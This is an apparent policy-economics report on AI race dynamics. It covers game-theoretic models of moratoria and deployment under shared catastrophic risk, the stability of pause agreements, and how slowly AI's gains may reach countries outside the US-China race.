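On these figures, a moratorium is often in both countries' interest. The last row shows that a lower risk can lead to a worse result, because a less cautious pair of countries would race at a 5% risk but might agree to pause at 15%.

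The answer also depends on how bad losing would be. If the winner would dominate the loser, the loser's citizens have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from winning, so C is smaller. In the first row of the table, both countries should race if they expect defeat to cut their citizens' consumption by about 60% or more.

The model assumes that a pause does no harm, so racing can never be good for the two countries together. Bostrom's work suggests otherwise, because people who might have lived much longer die during a delay. Including those deaths would narrow the range of conditions under which both countries want to stop.

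Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as very harmful. They cite warnings from scientists since 2023, the creation of national AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is stronger evidence of concern than of willingness to give anything up. The American institute has become CAISI, which has a budget of up to $10 million.

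### Deploying at an expected loss

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The first section used his model to compare a leader's threshold for deployment with a planner's. With the same numbers, a 90% chance of safety and a loss of 100 to each player from ruin, each player's expected loss from ruin is 10. If investment also costs 1, a leader that weighs only the gains and losses of deploying should wait until the prize is worth 12.2, while a planner who counts ruin for both players should wait until it is worth 23.3.

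A player that expects its rival to deploy makes a different comparison:

- Going first is worth 0.9 × the prize, minus 10 for the risk of ruin, minus 1 for the investment.
- Letting the rival go first is worth minus 10, because ruin would reach both players.

The 10 appears in both lines and cancels, so each player should deploy for any prize above 1.1. With a prize of 2, deploying has an expected value of −9.2, which is still better than the −10 from not deploying. Tan calls the range of prizes between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it. If ruin means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, deployment is not worth its risk until the prize reaches 112, yet both players still deploy for any prize above 1.1.

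For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction, would slow the race. Fear of a catastrophe can even speed it up. A country that thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80% should deploy first even if there is no prize for winning. Leaders of several American AI companies have given a version of this argument for building the technology themselves, though rivals cannot all be right that their own system is the safest.

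The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy at that moment. The next table gives the smallest prize for which a country should deploy when holding back might mean that nobody deploys.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Smallest prize if ruin costs 100 | Smallest prize if ruin costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

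Even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. Tan's result is best read as describing the last days of a race, when both systems are ready, and he makes a similar distinction himself. A RAND study of countries' choices before a race begins found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the period in between. Two firms see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, on a scale where a firm's top development speed is 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of disaster. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

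If both firms slow down to match safety research, they give up profit growth of (1 − g) × (α − β). If the risk of disaster is lower than this, the model predicts that they will race. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g) × α, and if the risk is higher than that, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two levels, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. The risk deters these firms from racing because they can reduce it by slowing down, whereas a player in Tan's model can't reduce it by waiting.

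Secrecy weakens this restraint. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care only about profit, but think the results might apply to the United States and China. They add that players who also cared about the wider harm would find it easier to hold back. Those players should include governments that care about their citizens' lives.

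Tan proposes sharing the prize as a remedy. If the follower receives a share S, a player should deploy once the prize exceeds 1 / (0.9 × (1 − 2S)). A 25% share raises this threshold only from 1.1 to 2.2. The follower would need a 47.6% share to raise it to the planner's threshold of 23.3, and an equal split would remove the incentive to go first. Modest sharing between rivals would therefore do little to slow a race this severe.

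He also considers making whoever deploys first put up a deposit, which it would lose if no independent body had certified the system as safe. The deposit would have to be twice what one player would lose from ruin, more than any government or company could pay. A smaller deposit would still help, but it would require an authority that both countries obey, and none exists.

### Competition among companies

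Countries race partly through companies, which also compete with other companies at home. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of companies, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as in Tan's suicide region. This happens because a more divided industry spends more of a fixed pool of resources on speed and less on safety.

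In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure two separate incentives that push companies to go too fast. Companies compete for a prize, because a company that arrives earlier is more likely to lead the market. They also don't count the harm their speed does to other companies' prospects of survival.

Gan's main example places three competing American companies in the AI Futures Project scenario described earlier, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that best served their joint interest, development would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. If the companies no longer competed for the prize but still ignored the harm to one another, they would slow down enough to lower the risk to 12%. If they took that harm into account but still competed for the prize, the risk would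 be 33%.

The size of each effect depends on which incentive is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% of the gap, and the uncounted hazard explains more.

These numbers come from a scenario, not from data on companies. Gan assumes that companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The finding that the contest matters a great deal therefore follows partly from that assumption.

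The paper is also about companies, not nations. In its model, each company gains from reaching advanced AI early and shares none of that gain with the others, so it takes too much risk for the same reason as a nation that keeps AI's gains for itself.

One company slowing by itself would bring only about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. If one of the three slows to the rule's pace, the other two cut research from 50% of their computing power to only 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

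The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains no such rule. President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed it on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

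Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race because it doesn't change what a company gains by going faster. It could still make the race safer. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would respond by putting more into capability research too. If the companies also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. No one knows whether the audits will increase the computing power used for safety at all, and the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results.

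### What one country can do alone

The accord binds only American companies, so its effect on the world also depends on what a foreign rival does. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a follower country that is six months behind and doesn't slow down. At first, most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

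| Leading country's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 25% of computing power for safety | 57% | 99% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

In the first column of results, a leader that wants to be careful has about a year in which it can stop, lower everyone's risk and keep its lead. But these gains depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other's AI. If the second country goes on to reach the same level with its weaker safety research, most of the benefit disappears.

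The last row shows a drawback of the risk ceilings described earlier. In this model, a ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%. However, it slows the leader most at the end, when its systems are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up, with equally dangerous systems and less safety knowledge. A regulator that looked only at American companies would miss the follower's risk and think the policy had worked.

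### How long a pause agreement could last

Both countries could instead agree to stop. If they did so for 24 months and continued safety research, Gan puts the global risk at 7%, again assuming that the first arrival ends the danger. If it does not, the figure is 79%. The agreement also has to survive the temptation to cheat, so Gan models each country's choices with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
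|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race, with a payoff of 1.0, compared with 3.2 for cheating successfully and 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. An agreement can therefore work without near-certain detection, though with a 32% chance of being caught, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

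The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a cheat. In the model, computing power doubles every six months even while both sides keep the agreement, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. Inspectors therefore have to work harder each month to keep the same 32% chance of catching a secret project in time.

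Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so neither will accept inspections whose burden exceeds that. In the example, the burden reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the response window is down to 6.9 months. After that, the countries will no longer keep the agreement voluntarily.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
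| Inspections cost twice as much | Never begins |
| A country needs two months to respond to cheating | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never begins |

The AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement, called Plan A, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's figures, the pause would need much cheaper inspections or a stronger reason to cooperate. A wider gap between the two countries would also help. If ideas spread to the follower half as fast, it would need almost 15 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. But the secrecy used to slow that spread could also delay AI's gains in other countries, which would lower the global limit.

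Month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan assumes the value each government puts on survival and on control, the catastrophe risk in each case, the cost of inspections and the leader's 12-month response window. He says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The payoffs also assume lower risks than the rest of the paper. If the example used the scenario's 80% risk from a race, a threat to restart development would not be believable at first, since the race would probably be fatal. The agreement would then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The more robust finding is that a pause that starts out stable may not stay stable, even if neither side appears to move.

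### What Washington and Beijing have said

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not explain what they would be, and China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

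A channel for incidents could be useful if the countries are in the Trust range, where each would pause if it believed the other would. But it is much more limited than the arrangements in Gan's model, which include counting chips, auditing data centres and restarting quickly if the other side cheats.

Trump's public position is also closer to a race. In September he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In Roussel and colleagues' terms, that is a winner's advantage of 1. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts disagree, because espionage could make any lead short-lived.

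They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the chance that China would deploy whatever America did is well below the 100% that Tan's result requires. Supporters of racing point to Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weaker evidence of China's intentions than a government's, but the two could become hard to tell apart if Beijing concluded that Washington was racing.

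Rendall and colleagues add the risk of war, which the race models leave out. They fear that a race would push governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and leave them unsure which country was stronger. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres. They consider such an attack unlikely while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, but more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving very fast. Counting the risk of war would make racing less attractive to both countries.

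### Countries outside the race

None of these models includes gains or losses for other countries. Tan's planner counts ruin twice, once for each player, but only about a fifth of the world's people live in the United States and China. Counting everyone would multiply the loss by about five, and the planner's threshold would rise from 23 to about 112 if nobody else gained anything. If other countries gained in proportion to their populations, the total prize would also be five times as large, so the planner's decision would not change.

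The omission matters even if the two rivals cooperate perfectly. Suppose they agree to share AI's gains, so that consumption rises tenfold in both countries and stays the same everywhere else. With γ at 1 and the incomes from the earlier example, the two governments together would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 32%, while a global planner would accept at most 9%. An agreement between the two countries could therefore remove the pressure to rush and still allow more than three times the global planner's limit.

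Third countries might also object to a moratorium. They would get the protection without giving up a lead, but they would wait longer for new medicines and economic growth. They have no influence over the length of the pause in any of the models here.

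## Access to frontier AI in 2026 and the record of earlier technologies

Countries outside the US-China race cannot slow it, and they have little say over when its gains reach them. How long they wait largely determines whether a developer nation takes too much or too little risk on their behalf. In the two-country example with γ = 1, the national and global risk limits are equal when the diffusion lag is about nine years.

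### How long earlier technologies took to spread

Few countries recorded the year in which they first used a technology, so the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn inferred it from how the technology's use grew. In their model, a country gains most from the first few versions of a new technology, so use climbs steeply and then settles into steady growth. A country where growth is still slowing toward that steady rate must therefore have started recently. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) applied this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. An earlier draft (2008) put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39, and attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person to the timing of adoption.

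The 45-year average is not directly comparable with the nine-year figure, because Comin and Hobijn count from the year of invention, and rich countries also took decades to adopt many inventions. The gap between early and late adopters of the same technology is a closer match to the diffusion lag.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization. In the table, early adopters are countries at the 10th percentile of the paper's estimates and late adopters are those at the 90th.

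| Technology (year of invention) | Average years from invention to adoption | Early adopters | Late adopters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (1882) | 49 | 19 | 71 | 52 |
| Cars (1885) | 39 | 12 | 66 | 54 |
| Kidney transplants (1954) | 14 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| Personal computers (1973) | 14 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Internet (1983) | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 4G mobile networks (2009) | 2 | −1 | 4 | 5 |

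The −1 for 4G is an estimation error, since no country can adopt a technology before its invention. The gap is below nine years for all three digital technologies and above 50 for electricity and cars. The digital figures probably make adoption in the poorest countries look faster than it was, because the data are incomplete. Fink and colleagues kept only the 57% of cases that gave plausible and precise estimates, and the 4G row covers just 32 countries. The data cover about 12 technologies for each African country, compared with almost 30 for each advanced economy.

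The trend lines also show the gap narrowing. The typical wait for a technology invented in 1820 was 39 years in advanced economies and 94 in developing ones. For one invented in 1900, it was 23 and 35 years, and for one invented around 1980, it was the same in both. Advanced economies have since moved ahead again by about a year, but that result rests on only 12 estimates for them, all for mobile networks.

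### Technologies that arrive but see little use

A country that gets a technology soon after the leader does not necessarily gain as much from it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates the date when a technology arrives in a country from how heavily the country then uses it. On a graph of telephone lines relative to GDP, starting late shifts a country's curve to the right of the leader's, while using telephones less shifts it down permanently.

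A study of 25 technologies in 139 countries found that, over two centuries, the delay between a technology's arrival in rich countries and in poor ones shrank, while the gap in how much they used it grew. Non-Western countries use a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones. This comparison adjusts for the size of each economy, so low income alone does not explain the shortfall. Western incomes were 1.9 times non-Western incomes in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the study's model, the way technology spread accounts for about 75% of the increase, mainly through late arrival in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth.

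Fink and colleagues get a similar figure of 53%, except for mobile networks. They find that developing countries score 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, and interpret this as evidence that these countries skipped fixed telephone lines and went straight to mobile. But the scores compare the number of people within reach of a signal, whether or not they can afford to use it, with the size of the economy, so a poor country with good coverage gets a very high score. For the internet, which is a better guide to AI, the score is about 44%.

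The shortfall can also be measured by how many years ago the United States used a technology as much as another country does now. By that measure Vietnam was 14 years behind on personal computers in 1994, when it reached the American level of 1980. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences in the use of a typical technology shrink by 4% a year, so they halve in about 17 years. These gaps have closed three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. They also found that countries rank in much the same order for one technology after another, so the countries that were slow to use computers are likely to be slow to use AI.

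### Who uses AI now

Microsoft produces the most regular data on AI use, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that Microsoft starts from anonymised records of activity on its own products and scales them up to allow for people who use other devices or have none. The measure covers 147 economies and correlates strongly with GDP.

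The 2025 figures below are from Microsoft (2026), and the first-quarter 2026 figures are from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The second-quarter figures are from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's Global North is broadly the rich countries, and its Global South is all other countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | South as a share of North |
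|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 56% |

Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening. It has grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. If the South kept adding users at the past year's pace, it would reach the North's present level in about four and a half years. This estimate is rough because Microsoft switched from half-yearly to quarterly periods.

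The United States leads in building AI but ranks 21st in using it, at 33.0%, far behind the United Arab Emirates at about 70% and Singapore at 64.3%. Ireland, France and Norway are close to 50%. By this measure, rich countries without a frontier developer do not lag.

The measure counts a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as a person who has AI agents working all day. This is a serious limitation because intensity of use mattered most for twentieth-century incomes. The estimates are also less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

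Other sources measure whether people are able to use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the basics of electricity, an internet connection and computing. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* reports that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, compared with 93% in high-income countries. Fixed broadband costs 31% of average monthly income in low-income countries and 1% in high-income ones.

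High-income countries score far higher than others on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The index measures readiness rather than use, but a lack of skills clearly limits use. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article from the United Nations Development Programme, reports that fewer than one in five rural residents of Asia and the Pacific can do a basic spreadsheet calculation.

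Computing capacity is much more concentrated than AI use. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) puts more than 90% of frontier AI computing capacity in the United States and China. Most other countries have to rent advanced chips from the few that have them, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use. A chatbot needs little computing power per user, but a large workforce of AI agents needs a great deal, and a country that can only rent could be among the last to get access.

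### Restrictions on access in 2026

Until this year, almost any paying customer could use the best American models. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that this access is ending, and that the 193 countries with no frontier developer face the biggest risks from AI even if the technology is safe. American companies and officials have reason to restrict sales because rivals can copy a model by training a cheaper one on its answers, criminals can misuse it, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. Leicht expects them to serve trusted American buyers first.

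Leicht cites several events from 2026:

- In April, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos 5 to a limited list of users that included no firm or government outside the United States. When it planned to widen the list, Washington intervened, citing security and scarce computing power.
- OpenAI then made a limited release of its own cybersecurity model, Daybreak.
- The administration used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, which in effect cut off access to Claude Fable 5 around the world.

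Constantin's reporting on the White House supports the general picture. Leicht also counts the 30-day government review of new models as a restriction, but companies take part voluntarily, so it is a weaker control than the essay suggests.

By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. A permanent two-month lag would not compound by itself, although Leicht thinks it could do so quickly. If AI makes an economy grow by 10% a year, a country that is always two months behind stays about 1.6% poorer than it would otherwise be. In the two-country example, a two-month lag lowers the global limit only from 33.0% to 32.9%.

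Leicht's concern is stronger for activities in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as cyberattacks, financial trading and competition for customers, because a useful model may still lose to a better one. The export-control episode also suggests that the United States can cut off other countries whenever it chooses. If γ is 1, a 23% chance that the developer nation will keep AI's gains for good, with a 77% chance that it will share them at once, is enough to bring a global planner's limit down to the national one.

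Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main protection against being cut off from American models. If they stay only a few months behind the American frontier, American restrictions cannot set a country back by years as long as it has enough chips to run them. Leicht doubts this will last, because Chinese firms are falling further behind in computing power and seem to be giving up their commitment to open release.

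Countries may also lengthen the lag themselves. Leicht's main fear is that middle powers such as those in Europe will protect weak domestic AI companies with "buy domestic" rules, and then have to protect every industry that depends on them. Their citizens would live reasonably well and their economies would keep growing at the old pace, but they would miss most of AI's gains while still facing the full risk of extinction. If the whole world outside the developer nation ended up like this, the global limit in the example would be close to 1.9%.

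### Cheaper goods and new medicines

People can gain from AI without using it, by buying what others make with it. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, studied how the benefits of innovation were divided in the US economy between 1948 and 2001. He found that most went to consumers through lower prices. Innovators kept about 2.2% of the total, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. They captured about 7% at first, but their profits then eroded.

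If AI followed that pattern, the country that developed it could not keep much of the gains. Americans account for about 17% of world consumption. If American companies kept 2.2% of the value and buyers everywhere shared the rest in proportion to their spending, about 19% of the gains would go to Americans and 81% to people abroad.

That is the optimistic case, because lower prices reach foreigners only for things that cross borders, and services such as haircuts do not. Nordhaus's figure is also an average across an economy with many competitors. He calculated that the stock market boom of the late 1990s would have made sense if new technology firms could keep 90% of the value they created. If a few AI companies managed that, about 92% of the gains would go to Americans. Leicht assumes that American developers will take most of the gains, so the disagreement with Nordhaus's record is largely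 about how much competition AI companies will face. Open-weight models also matter because they hold prices down.

New medicines are the main gain in Bostrom's model, and the earlier example based on it assumed that they reached other countries after 25 years. The three medical procedures in Fink and colleagues' data (heart surgery, kidney transplants and liver transplants) reached the sampled countries an average of 13 to 19 years after invention, and the gap between early and late adopters was 9 to 15 years. Both are shorter than the assumed 25 years. But each sample contains only 16 to 24 countries and probably excludes the poorest.

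Pills are easier to deliver than transplants, but someone has to develop them first. Rethink Priorities reports that neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12% of the global disease burden and receive less than 1% of research spending. Drug developers using AI will follow the same market incentives unless governments or donors pay for other research. A treatment for ageing would be less neglected because rich people need it too.

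### How AI could make other countries poorer

The first two channels can only help a country, but the third, trade, can leave it worse off than if the AI had never existed. Many poorer countries earn foreign currency by selling work that costs more in rich countries, such as sewing clothes or answering customers' calls. If AI does that work for less, their export prices fall.

A hypothetical country consumes 100 units a year, making 80 at home and importing 20, which it pays for by exporting call-centre services. AI halves the price that foreign clients will pay for those services and makes imports 10% cheaper. The country's export earnings now buy about 11 units of imports instead of 20, so its consumption falls by about 9%. To offset this loss, imports would have to become 50% cheaper, or the country would have to use AI to raise its output at home by about 11%. The net effect therefore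 depends on both how much its exports fall in value and whether it can use AI itself.

Forecasts of job losses are imprecise. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) cites an expected loss of perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs in India over three years, while Kenya has been planning to add a million such jobs in five. It also reports that Bangladesh could lose 60% of its garment jobs within 15 years. The Center for Global Development gives the same percentage, but by 2030. AI Frontiers says it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

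The long-term harm could be larger than the lost sales. South Korea, which began with simple exports such as textiles, raised its income per person from $67 in 1953 to $33,000 in 2020. Workers learned skills in export factories and took them to other firms. Rethink Priorities adds that factories in poor countries, unlike farms and most services, have tended to catch up with the productivity of the world's best even where institutions are weak. It concludes that AI's gains in health and agriculture are real but that losing this path to growth could outweigh them.

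The two-country example leaves out growth that would happen without AI, so it misses the loss when AI slows that growth. If AI cuts a country's export-led growth from 4% a year to 2%, its consumption after 25 years is higher than today but 38% lower than it would have been without AI.

For the global planner, though, being left out of the gains matters far more than the direct loss. Suppose γ is 1, a quarter of people abroad lose 9% of their consumption, and everyone else in the world gains tenfold at once. The global limit is then 27.0%, compared with 27.3% if that quarter neither lost nor gained anything.

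### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

AI runs on phones, computers and networks that billions of people already have, so it can spread without the new wires and roads that electricity and cars needed. Microsoft calls AI's adoption the fastest in history. Better models also remove barriers to use without any action by the countries concerned. Microsoft links recent growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan partly to improvements in how models handle Asian languages. AI use in Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little online text, is still lower than their incomes and internet access would predict.

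AI may also reduce the need for skills whose scarcity slowed earlier technologies. A clinic without a radiologist can use software to check scans for tuberculosis. Text-message weather forecasts have raised yields by up to 66% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Rethink Priorities, and AI could make such forecasts more accurate. Many of these uses don't require a frontier model. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", cheap tools for specific tasks in local languages.

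The fast spread of a phone service doesn't guarantee fast economic growth, however. M-Pesa, a mobile payment system in East Africa, reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but Rethink Priorities finds much weaker evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy. A tenfold rise in consumption would require robots, power stations, buildings and medicines as well as software, and those physical goods are closer to the technologies that spread slowly and were used little.

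### Setting the evidence against nine years

The record suggests a lag of roughly five to eight years for digital technology and much longer for heavy equipment. The next table gives the global limit in the two-country example for several lags, with γ at 1 and a discount rate of 3%. The 14-year column uses Vietnam's lag in personal computers. The second row assumes people abroad get half the increase that Americans get, in line with historical differences in use. The third leaves out half of the people abroad, about the share of the world that now lacks the basics. The national limit is 27.7% in every case.

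| Gain abroad if the AI works | No lag | 2 years | 5 years | 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's consumption rises tenfold | 33.0% | 31.8% | 29.9% | 24.9% |
| Everyone's consumption rises 5.5-fold | 27.0% | 25.9% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| Half gain tenfold, half gain nothing | 20.4% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.9% |

If the gains eventually reached everyone in full, a lag typical of digital technology would leave the developer nation slightly too cautious. In the lower two rows, the nation accepts too much risk even with no lag. The nation's risk limit matches the one that is best for the world if 23% of people abroad miss out for good, and far more than that lack a connection today. Many of them will get one, so the third row is probably too pessimistic over several decades.

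Judging by the historical record, low use is therefore a bigger worry than late arrival, at least when γ is 1. Setting γ to 2 gives more weight to gains for the poor but places an implausibly low value on their present lives. In that case, the nation would still accept less risk than would be best for the world, unless about seven in eight people abroad gain nothing.

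## Catastrophes short of extinction that harm some nations more than others

The calculations so far assume that a failed AI kills everybody, but many of the disasters experts fear would leave most people alive. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reported that a Lancet commission of 37 experts ranked those two dangers highest among 17 threats to human health this century. Either could kill a much larger share of one country's people than another's. A developer nation that expected to lose few of its citizens would then accept more risk than the rest of the world would want, even if it shared AI's gains fully.

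### The formula with unequal deaths

In the two-country example, the limit was G / (G + U), where G is the average gain from a working AI and U, the average utility of people's lives today, is what a failure destroys. If a failure kills only some people, the loss is smaller. Call it K, the average utility lost to deaths, which is the share of people who die multiplied by the utility of each life. The formula becomes

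limit = G / (G + K).

If everyone dies, K equals U and the result is the same as before.

Suppose that γ is 1 and that a disaster would kill 2% of people in the developer nation and 20% of people abroad. Survivors would go on living as they do now. A successful AI raises consumption tenfold, which increases the utility of each person who benefits by 2.30.

- For the developer nation, K is 0.02 × 6, or 0.12. Its limit is 2.30 / 2.42, or 95%.
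- For the global planner, K is 0.04 × 0.02 × 6 + 0.96 × 0.20 × 4.61, or 0.89. If the gains reach everyone at once, the limit is 2.30 / 3.19, or 72%.
- If nobody abroad gains, the planner's G falls to 0.09 and the limit to about 9%.

The next table compares this disaster with others.

| Deaths at home | Deaths abroad | National limit | Global limit, gains reach everyone | Global limit, no gains abroad |
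|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 27.7% | 33.0% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 20% | 95.0% | 72.1% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 65.7% | 71.1% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 2% | 65.7% | 94.4% | 40.3% |

At a 95% risk of catastrophe, the nation's limit, the expected death toll is about 6.5 million Americans and 1.5 billion people abroad. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates of what any government would accept.

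The limits are so high because the formula compares a small chance of death with an enormous gain. For an American with γ at 1, a tenfold rise in consumption is worth 38% as much as life, which far outweighs a 2% chance of dying. The example also assumes that the only alternative is never having the AI, and that a disaster leaves survivors no poorer. If American survivors permanently lost half their consumption, the national limit would fall from 95% to 74%.

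A smaller gain changes the figures much more. If the AI raised consumption by only 10%, the nation's limit would be 44%, while the planner's would be 10% with full diffusion and 0.4% with none. This smaller gain may be closer to the decision about a single new model, which brings only part of AI's eventual gains.

With γ at 2, the nation's limit is 88% and the planner's is 86% under full diffusion, so the gap almost disappears. This happens because the formula then places a low value on poorer people's lives, a problem described earlier. If γ is 1 and every life has a utility of 6, the planner's limits are 67% and 7%.

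A nation also has less self-interested reason to spend on safety if its citizens are less likely than others to die in a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone is equally likely to die. With the same cautious inputs, the $400 billion package described earlier would cost Americans more than it was worth to them if they were less than about 62% as likely to die as the average person.

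### An AI-assisted pandemic

AI could help someone without specialist training to design a pathogen, build it and make it resistant to treatment. COVID-19 provides the most detailed evidence on where a new disease kills people. Because many countries tested little and recorded causes of death poorly, researchers use excess deaths, the number beyond what they would have expected without the pandemic. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts the total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, 2.74 times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. Middle-income countries had 81% of the excess deaths, according to PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*.

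Most of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so death rates are a better guide. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pooled 20 studies covering 79 countries, found about 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income ones. The rates in poorer countries were about twice as high, compared with ten times in the example.

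The United States did worse than the world as a whole in the Covid-19 pandemic. Msemburi and colleagues estimate 932,000 excess deaths there, or about 0.28% of the population, compared with 0.19% worldwide. Regional death rates did not simply follow income. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* gives 270 excess deaths per 100,000 in central and eastern Europe and central Asia, 90 in high-income countries, and 24 in the region that includes China. The last figure covers a period before China lifted its strict controls.

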